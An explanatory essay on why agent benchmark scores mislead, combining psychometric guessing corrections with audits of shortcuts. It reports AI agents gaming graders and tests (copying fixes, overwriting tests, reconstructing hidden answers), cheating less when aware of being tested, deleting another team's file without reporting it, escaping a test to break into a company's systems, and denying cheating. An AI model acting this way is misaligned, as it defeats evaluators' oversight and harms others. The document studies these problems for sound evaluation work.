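They report five-fold consistency, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of five attempts at a task. Averaged over the 13 models, it was 20.8% on the full benchmark and 40.0% after they removed the faulty tasks. Half the tasks were faulty, so the average on those must have been about 1.6%. Faults lower this score sharply. If an ambiguous instruction makes half the conversations fail, an agent that otherwise never fails will succeed five times in a row only about 3% of the time.

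Some of these faults can also make a task easier for reasons unrelated to the skill being tested. If the expected answer includes a cancellation that the policy forbids, an agent can pass only by breaking the policy. The task then penalises part of the skill it was built to test, which may be why some stronger agents did worse.

The increase to 40.0% is good evidence that the original score was too low, but not a precise measure of how much. Removing tasks that agents usually fail raises the average even if some of those tasks are sound but hard. Informed reviewers also disagree about which tasks are faulty. An earlier review by a team at Amazon flagged 24 tasks, 20 of which Kirgis and colleagues also identified, so at least one team considered 29 tasks faulty. The procedure for the language models also stopped at the first passing run, so it could not find undeserved passes. Such passes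 do occur, since these tasks include the ones that Zhu and colleagues' do-nothing agent passed.

Other benchmarks have had similar errors. Kirgis and colleagues cite a scoring bug that made HCAST, a set of tasks used by METR, underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16%. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, the grader accepted too narrow a range of numerical answers and underestimated Claude Opus 4.5's performance by 17%. Researchers at Transluce, a non-profit research lab, improved performance on a cybersecurity test by 10% just by installing missing Python packages.

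### Correcting only for shortcuts

Because systematic error runs in both directions, the earlier sum can be written with two separate terms:

X = C + S<sub>easy</sub> − S<sub>hard</sub> + E

If an evaluator finds every shortcut and cancels those passes, S<sub>easy</sub> is removed and the score becomes C − S<sub>hard</sub> + E. On average, this corrected score is too low whenever faulty tasks or graders have failed a capable agent.

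Suppose an agent can solve 60 of 100 tasks. Faults in the benchmark make it fail ten of those (construct-irrelevant difficulty), and shortcuts let it pass ten of the 40 it can't solve (construct-irrelevant easiness). It scores 60, which is correct only because the two errors cancel. If the evaluator counts the shortcut passes as failures, the score drops to 50. Leaving random error aside, this correction brings a score closer to the truth only if there are more than twice as many shortcut passes as failures caused by faults. With 30 shortcut passes instead of ten, the raw score would have been 80, and the corrected score of 50 would be an improvement.

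The correction may still be useful for ranking agents. If the faults lower every agent's score by about the same amount, cancelling shortcut passes would put agent C back above agent B, even though all the scores would be too low.

Outcome checks produce both false passes and false failures, as *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (2026) also notes, so evaluators can't assume that either error is negligible. An evaluator who can read only some of the trajectories can estimate how common each error is by sampling separately from the passes and the failures. The sample should include failures because, as *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) explains, an evaluator can't tell an agent's mistake from a mistake in the evaluation without reading the record of the run.

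## Guessing and other success without the skill

A pass is weaker evidence of a capability the more often someone without that capability would also pass. Test developers met this problem early with multiple-choice tests, where an examinee who knows nothing still gets some answers right. They have since modelled it in three main ways.

### The correction for guessing

An early remedy was to deduct the points that an examinee probably gained by luck. As Frary (1988) explains in *NCME Instructional Module on Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests*, its designers assumed that an examinee either knows an answer or guesses blindly among the k options. A blind guesser gets one item right for every k − 1 wrong, so the wrong answers indicate how many right ones were lucky. With R right answers and W wrong ones, the corrected score is:

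R − W/(k − 1)

Blank items don't affect the score. Suppose an examinee answers 25 five-option items correctly and 12 incorrectly, and leaves 13 blank. The formula assumes that the 12 wrong answers came from 15 guesses, three of which were lucky, and subtracts those three from 25 to give a score of 22. Someone who guesses blindly on all 40 items of a four-option test can expect 10 right and 30 wrong, for a corrected score of zero.

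The formula works less well when people know something about an item but not enough to answer it. Lord (1974), in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, called the assumption that examinees either know or guess at random "usually totally implausible". In one of Frary's examples, an examinee can rule out one wrong option on each of 15 four-option items and guesses among the rest. On average, this yields five right and ten wrong, or 1⅔ points after the correction. An examinee who knows just as much but is too timid to guess gets nothing. The chance of success can also be far from 1/k. Shuford, in *How to Shorten a Test and Increase Its Reliability and Validity*, a 1960s report for the US Air Force, points out that excluding three options on a five-option item raises the chance from 1/5 to 1/2.

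If nobody leaves an item blank, the correction doesn't change the ranking, because every corrected score is the same linear function of the number right. On an agent benchmark that scores an unfinished task as a failure, agents would have no reason to leave anything blank, so the correction would lower their scores without reordering them.

### A floor for each item

Item response theory models the probability of a correct answer as a function of the examinee's ability, θ. Its three-parameter logistic model gives each item a floor:

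P(correct | θ) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e<sup>−a(θ − b)</sup>)

Here b is the item's difficulty, a is how sharply the item separates weaker from stronger examinees, and c is the probability of a correct answer that the curve approaches as ability falls. With a = 1, b = 0 and c = 0.25, an examinee whose ability is three units below b has a 29% chance of answering correctly. The chance is 63% for an examinee at b and 96% for one three units above b.

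Analysts usually estimate c from the answers instead of assuming that it equals 1/k. Many call c the guessing parameter, but Han (2012) argues in *Fixing the c Parameter in the Three-Parameter Logistic Model* that this name is a mistake. Lord had found that estimates of c were often below the success rate of blind guessing, probably because attractive wrong options draw weak examinees.

Han illustrates this with the question of how many prime numbers are less than 20. The answer is eight, but an examinee who thinks 1 is a prime will count nine. If nine is among the options, this examinee will probably choose it and be wrong. If the options are 0, 1, 8, 20 and 190, the same examinee can eliminate the other four and choose eight. Han would count this elimination as problem solving and fix c at 1/k, so that c represents only blind guessing. This makes c easier to interpret, but the ability estimate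 then includes skill at elimination.

The three-parameter model also gives every examinee the same floor on a given item. Sideridis and Alghamdi (2026), in *Modeling person guessing as a random effect*, replace it with a floor that depends on each person's tendency to guess. In simulations, their model recovered item difficulty more accurately than the three-parameter model, but they had generated the data from their own model, which gave it an advantage. Agents can also differ in their tendency to use shortcuts, as agents A and B did.

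### Slips and guesses

A third model asks whether an examinee has particular skills instead of placing everyone on one scale of ability. It is called DINA, for "deterministic inputs, noisy 'and' gate". The "and" means that an item requires all of its listed skills together. Junker and Sijtsma (2000), in *Cognitive Assessment Models with Few Assumptions, and Connections with Nonparametric IRT*, describe its two error rates for each item:

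- The guess rate, g, is the probability of a correct answer from someone who lacks at least one required skill.
- The slip rate, s, is the probability of a wrong answer from someone who has them all.

A skilled examinee succeeds with probability 1 − s, where s is the slip parameter, and an unskilled one succeeds with probability g, the guessing parameter. Junker and Sijtsma warn that, despite these names, real slips and guesses may be the least important reasons for a mismatch between skills and results. The item may be badly worded, the list of required skills may be wrong, or the examinee may have used another strategy.

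Their own data contain a likely example. Researchers had asked 417 schoolchildren to compare objects by deduction, for instance to infer that stick A is longer than stick C because A is longer than B and B is longer than C. The children also explained their answers, and Junker and Sijtsma credited a task only if a child had answered all its questions correctly by deduction. No child got credit on two tasks with wooden disks. The differences in size were fairly easy to see, and children seem to have answered some of the questions by comparing the disks by eye. That isn't guessing, but a correct answer reached that way is weak evidence that the child can deduce.

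DINA handles partial knowledge crudely, because it gives the same g to someone who lacks one skill and someone who lacks all of them. *Partial-Mastery Cognitive Diagnosis Models* (2022) describes a more general version, G-DINA, which starts with the probability of success for someone with none of the skills and adjusts it for each skill and combination of skills. For example, G-DINA can give an agent that can locate a bug but can't repair it a higher probability of passing than one that can do neither.

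### What one pass is worth

The same two rates apply to an agent on a task. The false-pass rate, g, is the probability that an agent without the intended capability passes by luck or by a shortcut. The miss rate, s, is the probability that a capable agent fails.

Suppose 100 agents have the capability and 100 do not, and each attempts the task once. With s = 0.1, 90 of the capable agents pass. If g = 0.38, 38 of the others also pass, so about 70% of the 128 passing agents have the capability. If g = 0.01, only one of the others passes, so about 99% of the 91 passing agents have it.

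This is an application of Bayes' rule. If π is the probability, before the test, that the agent has the capability, then:

P(capability | pass) = π(1 − s) / [π(1 − s) + (1 − π)g]

The prior matters as well. If only one agent in ten has the capability, a pass raises the probability that an agent has it to about 21% when g = 0.38 and to 91% when g = 0.01. The miss rate s has much less effect on the value of a pass when false passes are rare. With even odds and g = 0.01, raising s from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers the probability that a passing agent is capable only from 99% to 98%. But the same increase raises the probability that a failing agent is capable from 9% to 34%, which makes a failure much weaker evidence of incapacity.

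An evaluator can't work out g from the overall pass rate alone. With s = 0.1, a pass rate of 64% could mean that half the agents are capable and g is 0.38, or that 70% are capable and g is about 0.03. Statisticians say parameters are not identifiable when different values predict the same data. Maris and Bechger (2009), in *On interpreting the model parameters for the three parameter logistic model*, found a similar problem in that model. If all items separate examinees equally sharply, the data can't fully distinguish ability, difficulty and guessing. Estimating g therefore takes other evidence, such as runs by agents known to lack the capability.

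### Retries

Retries make a lucky pass more likely. If an agent without the skill has a 5% chance of passing on each attempt (g = 0.05), the probability that it passes at least once in ten independent attempts is 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 40%. An evaluator who reports only that the agent passed at least once has in effect raised g from 0.05 to about 0.40.

Developers commonly report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the probability that all k succeed. The table compares scoring rules for a skilled agent that passes 90% of the time and an unskilled one that passes 5% of the time, assuming an agent is equally likely to be either before testing.

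| Rule | Skilled agent meets it | Unskilled agent meets it | Probability of skill if met |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, which passes | 90% | 5% | 95% |
| At least one pass in ten | Almost 100% | 40% | 71% |
| At least five passes in ten | Over 99.9% | Under 0.01% | Over 99.9% |
| Ten passes in ten | 35% | Almost 0% | Almost 100% |

Ten straight passes are nearly conclusive evidence of skill here, but a skilled agent would fail to get all ten about two times in three. Counting the passes works better than requiring all ten or only one.

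The same agent can score very differently on the two measures. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks. Kimi-K3 passed 93.89% of the tasks at least once, the highest share of any model, but its estimated rate of passing all 20 attempts was only 17.60%. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on single attempts and second on passing every time. A low consistency score doesn't show that an agent was guessing, because an agent that passes each task 90% of the time would pass 20 times in a row only about 12% of the time.

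Feedback between attempts can help an unskilled agent too. In *GoldiBench* (2026), agents edit images to match a target. A random search tried different edits, got feedback on how close each result was, and kept the best. In three editing programs, it passed 3–6% of the middle-level tasks within four tries and 8–26% within 64. GPT-6.1, which also received feedback over four rounds, passed 51–73% in the same programs, so the extra tries alone can't explain most of its success.

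*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) treats pass@k and pass^k as optimistic and pessimistic bounds on an agent's capability. One agent solved an average of 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt, but only 15.5% on all five attempts. However, pass^k is a pessimistic bound only if passing requires the capability, and an agent that copies the fix from the commit history could pass every time without it.

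### The agent that does nothing

The clearest example of a reliable false pass comes from the do-nothing agent that Zhu and colleagues ran on τ-bench Airline. It passed 38% of the tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o passed 35%. Its pass@k and pass^k scores are equal for every k because it passes the same tasks every time.

An agent that does nothing passes because some customers ask for things that the airline's policy forbids, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. A capable agent looks up the booking, sees that the ticket is non-refundable and refuses. Both agents leave the database unchanged, so the outcome check can't distinguish them unless the task also requires particular words in the reply.

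The 38% amounts to 19 of the 50 tasks. For the do-nothing agent, g is 1 on those tasks and 0 on the other 31, so the 70% in the earlier calculation averages over two very different kinds of pass. If an evaluator is deciding between a capable agent with s = 0.1 and the do-nothing agent, a pass on one of the 19 tasks lowers the probability of capability slightly, from 50% to 47%, because the capable agent sometimes slips on those tasks and the do-nothing agent never does. A pass on any of the other 31 raises the probability to 100%, because the do-nothing agent always fails them.

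The examiners' formula, written for proportions, is (X − f)/(1 − f), where X is the score and f is the floor. It leaves a perfect score at 100%, whereas subtracting 38 points from every score would wrongly reduce it to 62%. Using the formula still means assuming that every agent benefits from the floor.

Suppose one agent passes all 19 inaction tasks and 12 of the other 31, while a second passes all 31 of the others but gives in to every forbidden request. Both score 62%, and the formula corrects both to 39%. That matches the first agent's success rate on the tasks that require action. The second agent passed all of those tasks, and none of its score came from inaction tasks. Reporting the two groups separately would show the difference.

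Leaving out the inaction tasks would also lose information, because knowing when to refuse or stop is a skill, and agents differ in it. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) includes analytical tasks on which the agent should go ahead and others on which it should stop. Over three attempts, GLM-5.3-Flash was less consistent on the tasks where it should stop, and Claude Sonnet 5 on those where it should go ahead. A builder could keep such tasks by pairing each forbidden request with a similar permitted one and giving credit only to an agent that handles both correctly, so that the do-nothing agent would fail every pair.

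### Measuring the floor

Running a do-nothing agent is an easy way to find tasks whose starting state already passes the check. Yet Zhu and colleagues found that several well-known benchmarks, including WebArena and OSWorld, had no reported results for any trivial agent.

A random agent shows how often undirected actions succeed. *CogArena* (2026), a benchmark of behavioural experiments for agents, used a script that presses random valid keys. It ran the script ten times on each of ten tasks and scored it with the same code as the real agents. After an earlier run showed that random responses passed some checks too easily, *CogArena* tightened two checks, dropped one and replaced another.

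The success rate from acting at random can vary widely within one benchmark. In *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025), an agent that picks at random has a one-in-six chance of answering a six-option question correctly. On the benchmark's 43 planning tasks, random actions reached the goal within 1,000 steps with an average probability of 0.399. A single average for the whole benchmark would hide this difference.

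An information-deprived agent works without something the task is supposed to require, much as the students answered SAT questions without the passages. An evaluator could withhold the airline's policy or the description of the bug. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) withholds interaction. Its control agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, sees the initial scene but must choose one action without trying anything first. Whatever it solves does not require learning from experiment. This baseline can reveal more than a random agent because the model can still use its other knowledge.

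The floor can be above zero even if no runs pass. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) makes this point about success rates in general. If g is 0.05, ten independent runs will produce no passes about 60% of the time. A floor measured with a trivial agent may also be too high for a real one. The GPT-4o agent scored below the do-nothing agent, much as weak examinees can do worse than blind guessing. This was presumably because the GPT-4o agent sometimes changed the database when it should have left it alone.

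The more serious limitation is that trivial agents miss shortcuts that take skill to find. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming tasks, the tests were in a password-protected archive, but Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could list and overwrite its files without the password. An agent could score 100% without solving any task by replacing the tests with one that always passes. A do-nothing agent would never do this, and a random one almost certainly wouldn't. An evaluator who relied on these trivial agents might set g at 0.01 and conclude that a passing agent was 99% likely to have the capability. But g is close to 1 for an agent that knows how to replace the tests and is willing to, so a pass from that agent is almost no evidence of the capability.

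Finding such shortcuts requires capable agents, and evaluators can instruct some of them to look only for exploits. In *HealthAgentBench* (2026), several frontier agents attempt each task before it is added to the benchmark. The developers then read the transcripts, with help from language models, and redesign any task in which an agent found an unintended shortcut, such as a leaked evaluation script. This can catch only the shortcuts that those agents took, so a more capable agent may later find others.

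## Task artifacts that agents use

Researchers have to read trajectories to find out which shortcuts agents take in ordinary runs. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, researchers at Tencent and two universities audited 2,385 trajectories from 15 agent benchmarks. They sorted task artifacts into five groups by where the artifacts enter the test: reachable answers, hidden state, predictable task generation, revealing feedback and the grading pipeline.

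### Reachable answers

An answer is reachable if public or familiar material gives the agent the solution, or something close to it. Most of the cases in the audit come from Frontier Science, OpenAI's benchmark of scientific research tasks. Agents are supposed to derive or analyse a result independently, but many searched for the task's source paper and copied its solution. Agents that found the paper usually passed, so the score also measured how persistently they searched.

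### Hidden state

Hidden state is information that the task withholds but the agent can read anyway. It may be tests, the correct labels, or a setting that the agent should infer, such as the number of groups in a dataset. In one bug-repair task from SWE-bench Pro, the agent could read both the corrected code and the hidden tests in its working environment. It ran the tests, checked that its files matched the corrected ones exactly, and submitted what was in effect the project's own patch.

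The later fix in the leap-year example is also a task artifact, because it was in the agent's copy of the repository. If the agent had found the same fix on the project's public website, it would have been a reachable answer. The two shortcuts need different remedies, because blocking internet access does not remove files already in the environment. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a real case in which the model IQuest-Coder-V1 had a reported score of 81.4% on SWE-bench but got roughly a quarter of its correct answers by copying fixes from the commit history.

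### Predictable task generation

Many benchmarks generate their tasks with a program. If the program follows a regular pattern, an agent may be able to infer something the task was meant to hide. The auditors demonstrated this with a causal-discovery task, which gives the agent a table of measurements and asks which variables influence which. The answer is a graph with arrows from causes to effects and no loops.

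The direction of the arrows is the hard part. Suppose the table covers rain, wet roads and accidents, and that rain and accidents are unrelated among days with equally wet roads. Three graphs fit this pattern:

- rain → wet roads → accidents
- rain ← wet roads ← accidents
- rain ← wet roads → accidents

Without further assumptions, more data of the same kind can't distinguish these graphs. But the generator in this task listed every cause before its effects, so an agent that assumes this order needs to consider only earlier columns as possible causes. If the columns are rain, wet roads and accidents, only the first graph remains. Of the 25 loop-free graphs on three variables, only eight fit a given order. The order settles the direction of every arrow, so the agent only has to work out which of the three possible arrows exist, and ordinary regression can help with that.

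Restricting the possible causes in this way raised the score from 0.018 to 0.639. The code looked legitimate because it read no forbidden file and assumptions about structure are common in causal discovery. A reviewer would notice that the score no longer reflected causal inference only if they knew how the generator ordered its columns. Shuffling the columns removes the shortcut. Because the auditors constructed this case as a probe, it shows how much such a regularity can raise a score, but not how often agents use one.

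### Revealing feedback

Feedback reveals too much if an agent can work out hidden information from the grader's responses alone. This happened during the development of EdgeBench, another agent benchmark. One task reported the error on each hidden case after every submission, and an agent used these errors to reconstruct the hidden target values over more than 400 submissions. Feedback is often a proper part of a task, since engineers also test their work, read the errors and try again. But here it was detailed and plentiful enough for the agent to recover the answers without solving the intended problem. The auditors found no instance of this in their own 2,385 trajectories.

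### The grading pipeline

The grading pipeline includes everything that runs, times and marks the agent's work. It creates a shortcut if an agent can change or bypass the marking, or exploit how the pipeline measures performance. In another constructed case, a benchmark ran a routine several times as a warm-up and then timed it on the same inputs. The agent's code stored the results during the warm-up, so the benchmark timed a lookup of about 0.009 milliseconds instead of the algorithm. Storing results is common practice and was misleading here only because the benchmark reused its inputs.

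### From exposure to a misleading score

The audit describes three steps that lead to a distorted score. In the first, Expose, the task gives the agent access to information or control it was not meant to have. In the second, Exploit, the agent uses this access to obtain or improve its score. In the third, Mislead, an evaluator takes the score as evidence of the intended capability and so overestimates the agent.

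A task from AutoLab, a benchmark of research and engineering problems, has all three links. It asks the agent to search for a sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts 16 inputs in order, with as few comparisons as possible. The task identifies a known, publicly documented solution with 60 comparisons. The agent wrote out that solution, its trajectory contained no search, and the grader gave it full marks.

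If an agent reads an exposed file but doesn't use it, its submission and score are the same as they would have been without the file. Agents often have to look through unfamiliar directories, so an evaluator who rejected every run that opened the wrong file would discard some genuine solutions. In several runs on MLS-Bench, a machine-learning research benchmark, the agent read a held-out file but used nothing from it in its submission, and the auditors did not count these scores as misleading. They also accept a score if the agent copied exposed labels but got no credit for them.

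It's harder to show that an agent didn't use a file than that it did. Copied labels show up in the submission, but looking at the hidden tests might only influence which of two approaches the agent chooses. The audit therefore records separate confidence levels for whether an exposure existed and whether it affected the score.

A score can also mislead even when the agent takes no shortcut. On WildClawBench, a benchmark of long practical tasks, one agent was supposed to summarise a book chapter. It read the chapter and stopped without writing anything, but the grader gave it full marks.

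When a suitable comparison exists, the audit measures the distortion as a gap:

G = S<sub>exploit</sub> − S<sub>intended</sub>

S<sub>exploit</sub> is the score with the shortcut, and S<sub>intended</sub> is the score on the same task without it. An evaluator can obtain S<sub>intended</sub> by repairing the task and rerunning it, or by using comparable runs that did not have the shortcut. For the causal-discovery task, the gap G is 0.639 − 0.018 = 0.621. The audit reports five such gaps.

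| Case | Source | Gap | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty summary on WildClawBench | Grading pipeline | 1.00 | Score after checking that the submission was valid |
| EdgeBench task | Grading pipeline | 0.859 | Paired scores from EdgeBench's developers |
| EdgeBench task | Revealing feedback | 0.835 | Paired scores from EdgeBench's developers |
| Causal discovery | Predictable generation | 0.621 | Score without the ordering clue |
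| Frontier Science subset | Reachable answers | 0.447 | Runs that did not closely match the source paper |

All five gaps are large, but they come from selected cases and are not averages for whole benchmarks. The Frontier Science figure is the average score of runs that closely matched the source paper (0.850) minus the average of the remaining runs (0.403). It is less secure than a figure from a repaired rerun, because the two sets of runs may have differed in other ways.

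A shortcut's effect on a benchmark's average also depends on how often the shortcut occurs. A gap of 1.00 in one run out of 100 raises the average by 0.01, while a gap of 0.447 in two-thirds of the runs would raise it by about 0.30.

### What the audit found

The auditors' detector, HackDetect, works on finished runs. It first collects the task's rules, the trajectory, the submission and the grader's record. A deliberately broad filter then selects passages that might matter, such as a read from a private directory. GPT-5.5 judges these passages one at a time, and it can open the saved files but can't run anything. To label a score misleading because of a shortcut, it has to cite evidence that the exposure existed, that the agent used it and that the grader gave credit for the result. A final check rejects citations of events or lines that don't exist.

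The auditors checked the detector against hand labels on 53 Frontier Science runs, 38 of which people had labelled as transcriptions of a source. The detector flagged 31 runs, including 29 of those 38, for a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.76. It missed nine transcriptions and wrongly flagged two runs, so its counts for this shortcut are more likely to be too low than too high. It also matched all 21 hand labels on a set of MLS-Bench runs.

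The results vary greatly between benchmarks, partly because the auditors selected the trajectories in different ways.

| Trajectories | Audited | Positive |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Science (passing runs only) | 494 | 331 (67.0%) |
| AutoLab (one per task) | 36 | 24 (66.7%) |
| Five groups preselected as suspicious | 478 | 55 (11.5%) |
| Four other groups with some positives | 557 | 21 (3.8%) |
| Five groups with no positives | 820 | 0 |

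The 494 Frontier Science runs are the passes from 960 attempts by GPT-5.5 and Kimi-k2.6. The pass rate was 51%, but only 17% of attempts passed without a detected shortcut. The two models had similar shares of misleading passes, 65.0% and 69.7%, which suggests that the benchmark is largely the cause.

The AutoLab figure is almost the same, but it counts the tasks that contained an exposure, whether or not the agent used it. In one of the 24 tasks, the agent could have read the expected results of a database operation in the environment, but it ignored them and wrote a genuine solution. The paper's summary nevertheless describes the 66.7% as evidence of "exposures and reward hacking", where reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the intended task.

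The preselected groups came from SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, SWE-bench Multilingual, Terminal-Bench and WildClawBench. Their percentages don't show how common shortcuts are on those benchmarks, because the auditors chose trajectories that already looked suspicious. Even so, nearly nine in ten of those trajectories yielded no supported finding.

Outside Frontier Science, AutoLab and the preselected groups, the auditors found positives in 21 of 1,377 trajectories, or 1.5%. Five groups had no positives. Four of them came from internal test suites, so outsiders can't easily check that result. The fifth was 139 runs on MLS-Bench, the benchmark on which the auditors built their causal-discovery and timing probes. Shortcuts were possible on some of its tasks, but the detector found none in those runs.

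The audit also counts misleading scores by source, excluding AutoLab and the preselected groups. Reachable answers account for 303 of the 352 cases, hidden state for 36, predictable generation for seven and the grading pipeline for six. But 331 of the 352 come from Frontier Science, so this ranking mostly describes one benchmark. The auditors judged predictable generation the hardest source to detect, and they may have missed more of those cases.

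### What can be exploited and what agents exploit

Wang and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, examined the benchmarks instead of the trajectories. Their system, BenchJack, has a coding agent study a benchmark's code, list its flaws and build an exploit that scores as high as possible without doing the tasks. The exploit must go through the official scoring procedure and use only information and actions available to a model during a run.

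BenchJack got near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench, WebArena and OSWorld, without solving any tasks. It scored below 90% only on AgentBench. Wang and colleagues report 219 flaws in eight classes, most of which concern the grading pipeline. For example, some graders shared an environment with the agent, and others relied on test results that the agent could alter.

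These scores show what a determined attacker could do. On SWE-bench Verified, BenchJack's exploit falsified the test results. The audit found 23 positives among 106 suspicious trajectories from the same benchmark, but all 23 involved reachable answers. BenchJack was told to look for exploits and had studied the grading code, whereas an agent in an ordinary run is told to solve the task and may know little about how the grader works.

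An unused flaw still matters to a benchmark's developers, because the next agent may find it. It matters less for interpreting existing scores, provided the trajectories show that no agent used it.

Fixing these flaws can take several attempts. After one round of patches, almost none of the original exploits still worked, but BenchJack then found new ones. Only four of the patches reduced the share of exploitable tasks by more than half. Wang and colleagues kept patching the four benchmarks with sounder designs and got that share below 10%, reaching zero within three rounds for WebArena and OSWorld. They argue that benchmarks that run the agent and the grader in the same process can't be fixed by patches alone and need a different design.

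### How often current models take shortcuts

How often agents take shortcuts on an ordinary benchmark depends partly on how many shortcuts it contains, so some researchers plant them. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) adds detectable shortcuts to terminal tasks so that a program can count how often agents use them. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* tested 13 earlier models on tasks with natural-looking shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step, and found shortcut rates from 0% to 13.9%.

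More recently, Cawley (2026) reported in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, a TechRadar story of 6 December, that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. The story appears to be based on the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan had launched five days earlier. The tracker compares 20 models by the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines the tracker's figures with others from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

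| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven lowest cheating rates. This supports the claim about how their newest models compare with competitors', but a ranking at one point in time doesn't show how much either company has improved. New models don't necessarily have low rates. Gray Swan's reports on Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Gemini 4 Neon are six days apart, yet Hydrogen cheated more than twice as often.

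According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), Gray Swan's definition of cheating includes crossing a boundary that the agent should respect, as well as taking a shortcut to a pass. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of build files. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both had a cheating rate of 4.1% in Gray Swan's test, but peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, reports rates of about 10% for Fable 5.2 and 30% for Opus 5.5 on a benchmark still in development. On one task with a planted shortcut, Fable 5.2's rate fell from 34% to 7% when the prompt began with a statement that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same statement lowered the rate of its predecessor,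 Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls these results very tentative. If they hold up, a low rate on a recognisable test may partly reflect the model's awareness that it is being tested, and the rate in real use could be higher.

A low rate also gives little information about how serious the remaining cases are. InternetUA reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a controlled test and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face to look for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. That month, Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute had cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked.

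### Shortcuts that spread between agents

Many of these tests examine agents working alone. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied what happens when agents can see each other's work, using 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution fails. The instructions prohibited writing code to fit particular test inputs and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task, so an honest agent could not pass, however capable it was.

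When agents worked alone, 7% broke the rule. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, which labelled code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% cheated. Vaid traced the increase to a sentence in the instructions that explained how acceptance worked. When single agents were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and were not given the sentence.

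Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In a controlled comparison, adding one accepted cheat to the record raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6 Terra.

Catching cheats only partly prevented later agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheats in the record still cheated. A teammate's warning in the team chat helped more, especially before the cheat had been accepted. These results suggest that agents took the record as a sign that the cheat was permitted and also got a working method from it.

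Vaid also planted one cheating agent in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where every agent could see the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

These rates come from unusual tasks. On an ordinary task, an agent can also pass by solving the problem, so it may have less reason to copy a shortcut. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results show more about how cheating spreads than how often it starts.

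The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a cheat that nobody planted. One of 100 agents working on mathematical proofs found a gap in the grading program that let it pass off unproven statements as proved. The platform automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents looking for useful techniques found the false ones. The group soon had "solutions" to all 34 remaining problems.

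Vaid's results also make models harder to compare. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these experiments, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 runs where it could see a cheat that had been accepted. But it cheated in 4.1% of runs in Gray Swan's test and about 30% in peralice's. Vaid did not test GPT-6.2 Astra or Sol, so it is unclear whether their cheating rates would stay low if they saw another agent's shortcut accepted.

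Shared records also undermine an evaluator's assumption that runs are independent. If 100 agents can read one another's submissions, one agent's discovery of a shortcut can lead to dozens of false passes.

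## Telling a shortcut from a legitimate method

Whether an action is a shortcut depends on the capability the result is meant to show. Searching the web is a legitimate method on a test of online research, but it is a shortcut on a test of what a model already knows.

An evaluator therefore has to state the claim before judging the run. A developer could try to defend any score by choosing a convenient claim, such as "gets bugs fixed by whatever means are available". The copied leap-year fix supports that claim, but people who took the score as evidence of diagnosis would still be wrong.

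### Three tests

Three questions help to decide whether a method is a shortcut for a given claim:

- Rule test: did the instructions forbid the method?
- Removal test: would the agent still succeed without the thing it relied on?
- Fresh-task test: would the same method work on new tasks of the kind the claim covers?

The rule test takes the least work, because the evaluator only has to compare the trajectory with the instructions. However, it can miss shortcuts that the people writing the rules did not foresee. The copying agent in the leap-year example broke no rule, because its instructions did not mention the commit history.

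The removal test checks whether a pass depended on the suspected shortcut. For example, an evaluator could delete the later commits and run the agent again. But an agent would also fail without its text editor, which isn't a shortcut, so the evaluator must first decide what a capable agent may rely on. Passing the second run also doesn't show how the agent passed the first. If an agent copied every fix but could repair 30% of such bugs unaided, it would still pass about 30% of the reruns.

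The fresh-task test checks the capability claim most directly, because the claim is mostly about tasks the agent has not yet attempted. Its weak point is the requirement that the new tasks be "of the kind the claim covers", since those tasks may differ from the ones in the benchmark. If every new repository also contains its own later fix, the agent can still succeed on all of them by copying it.

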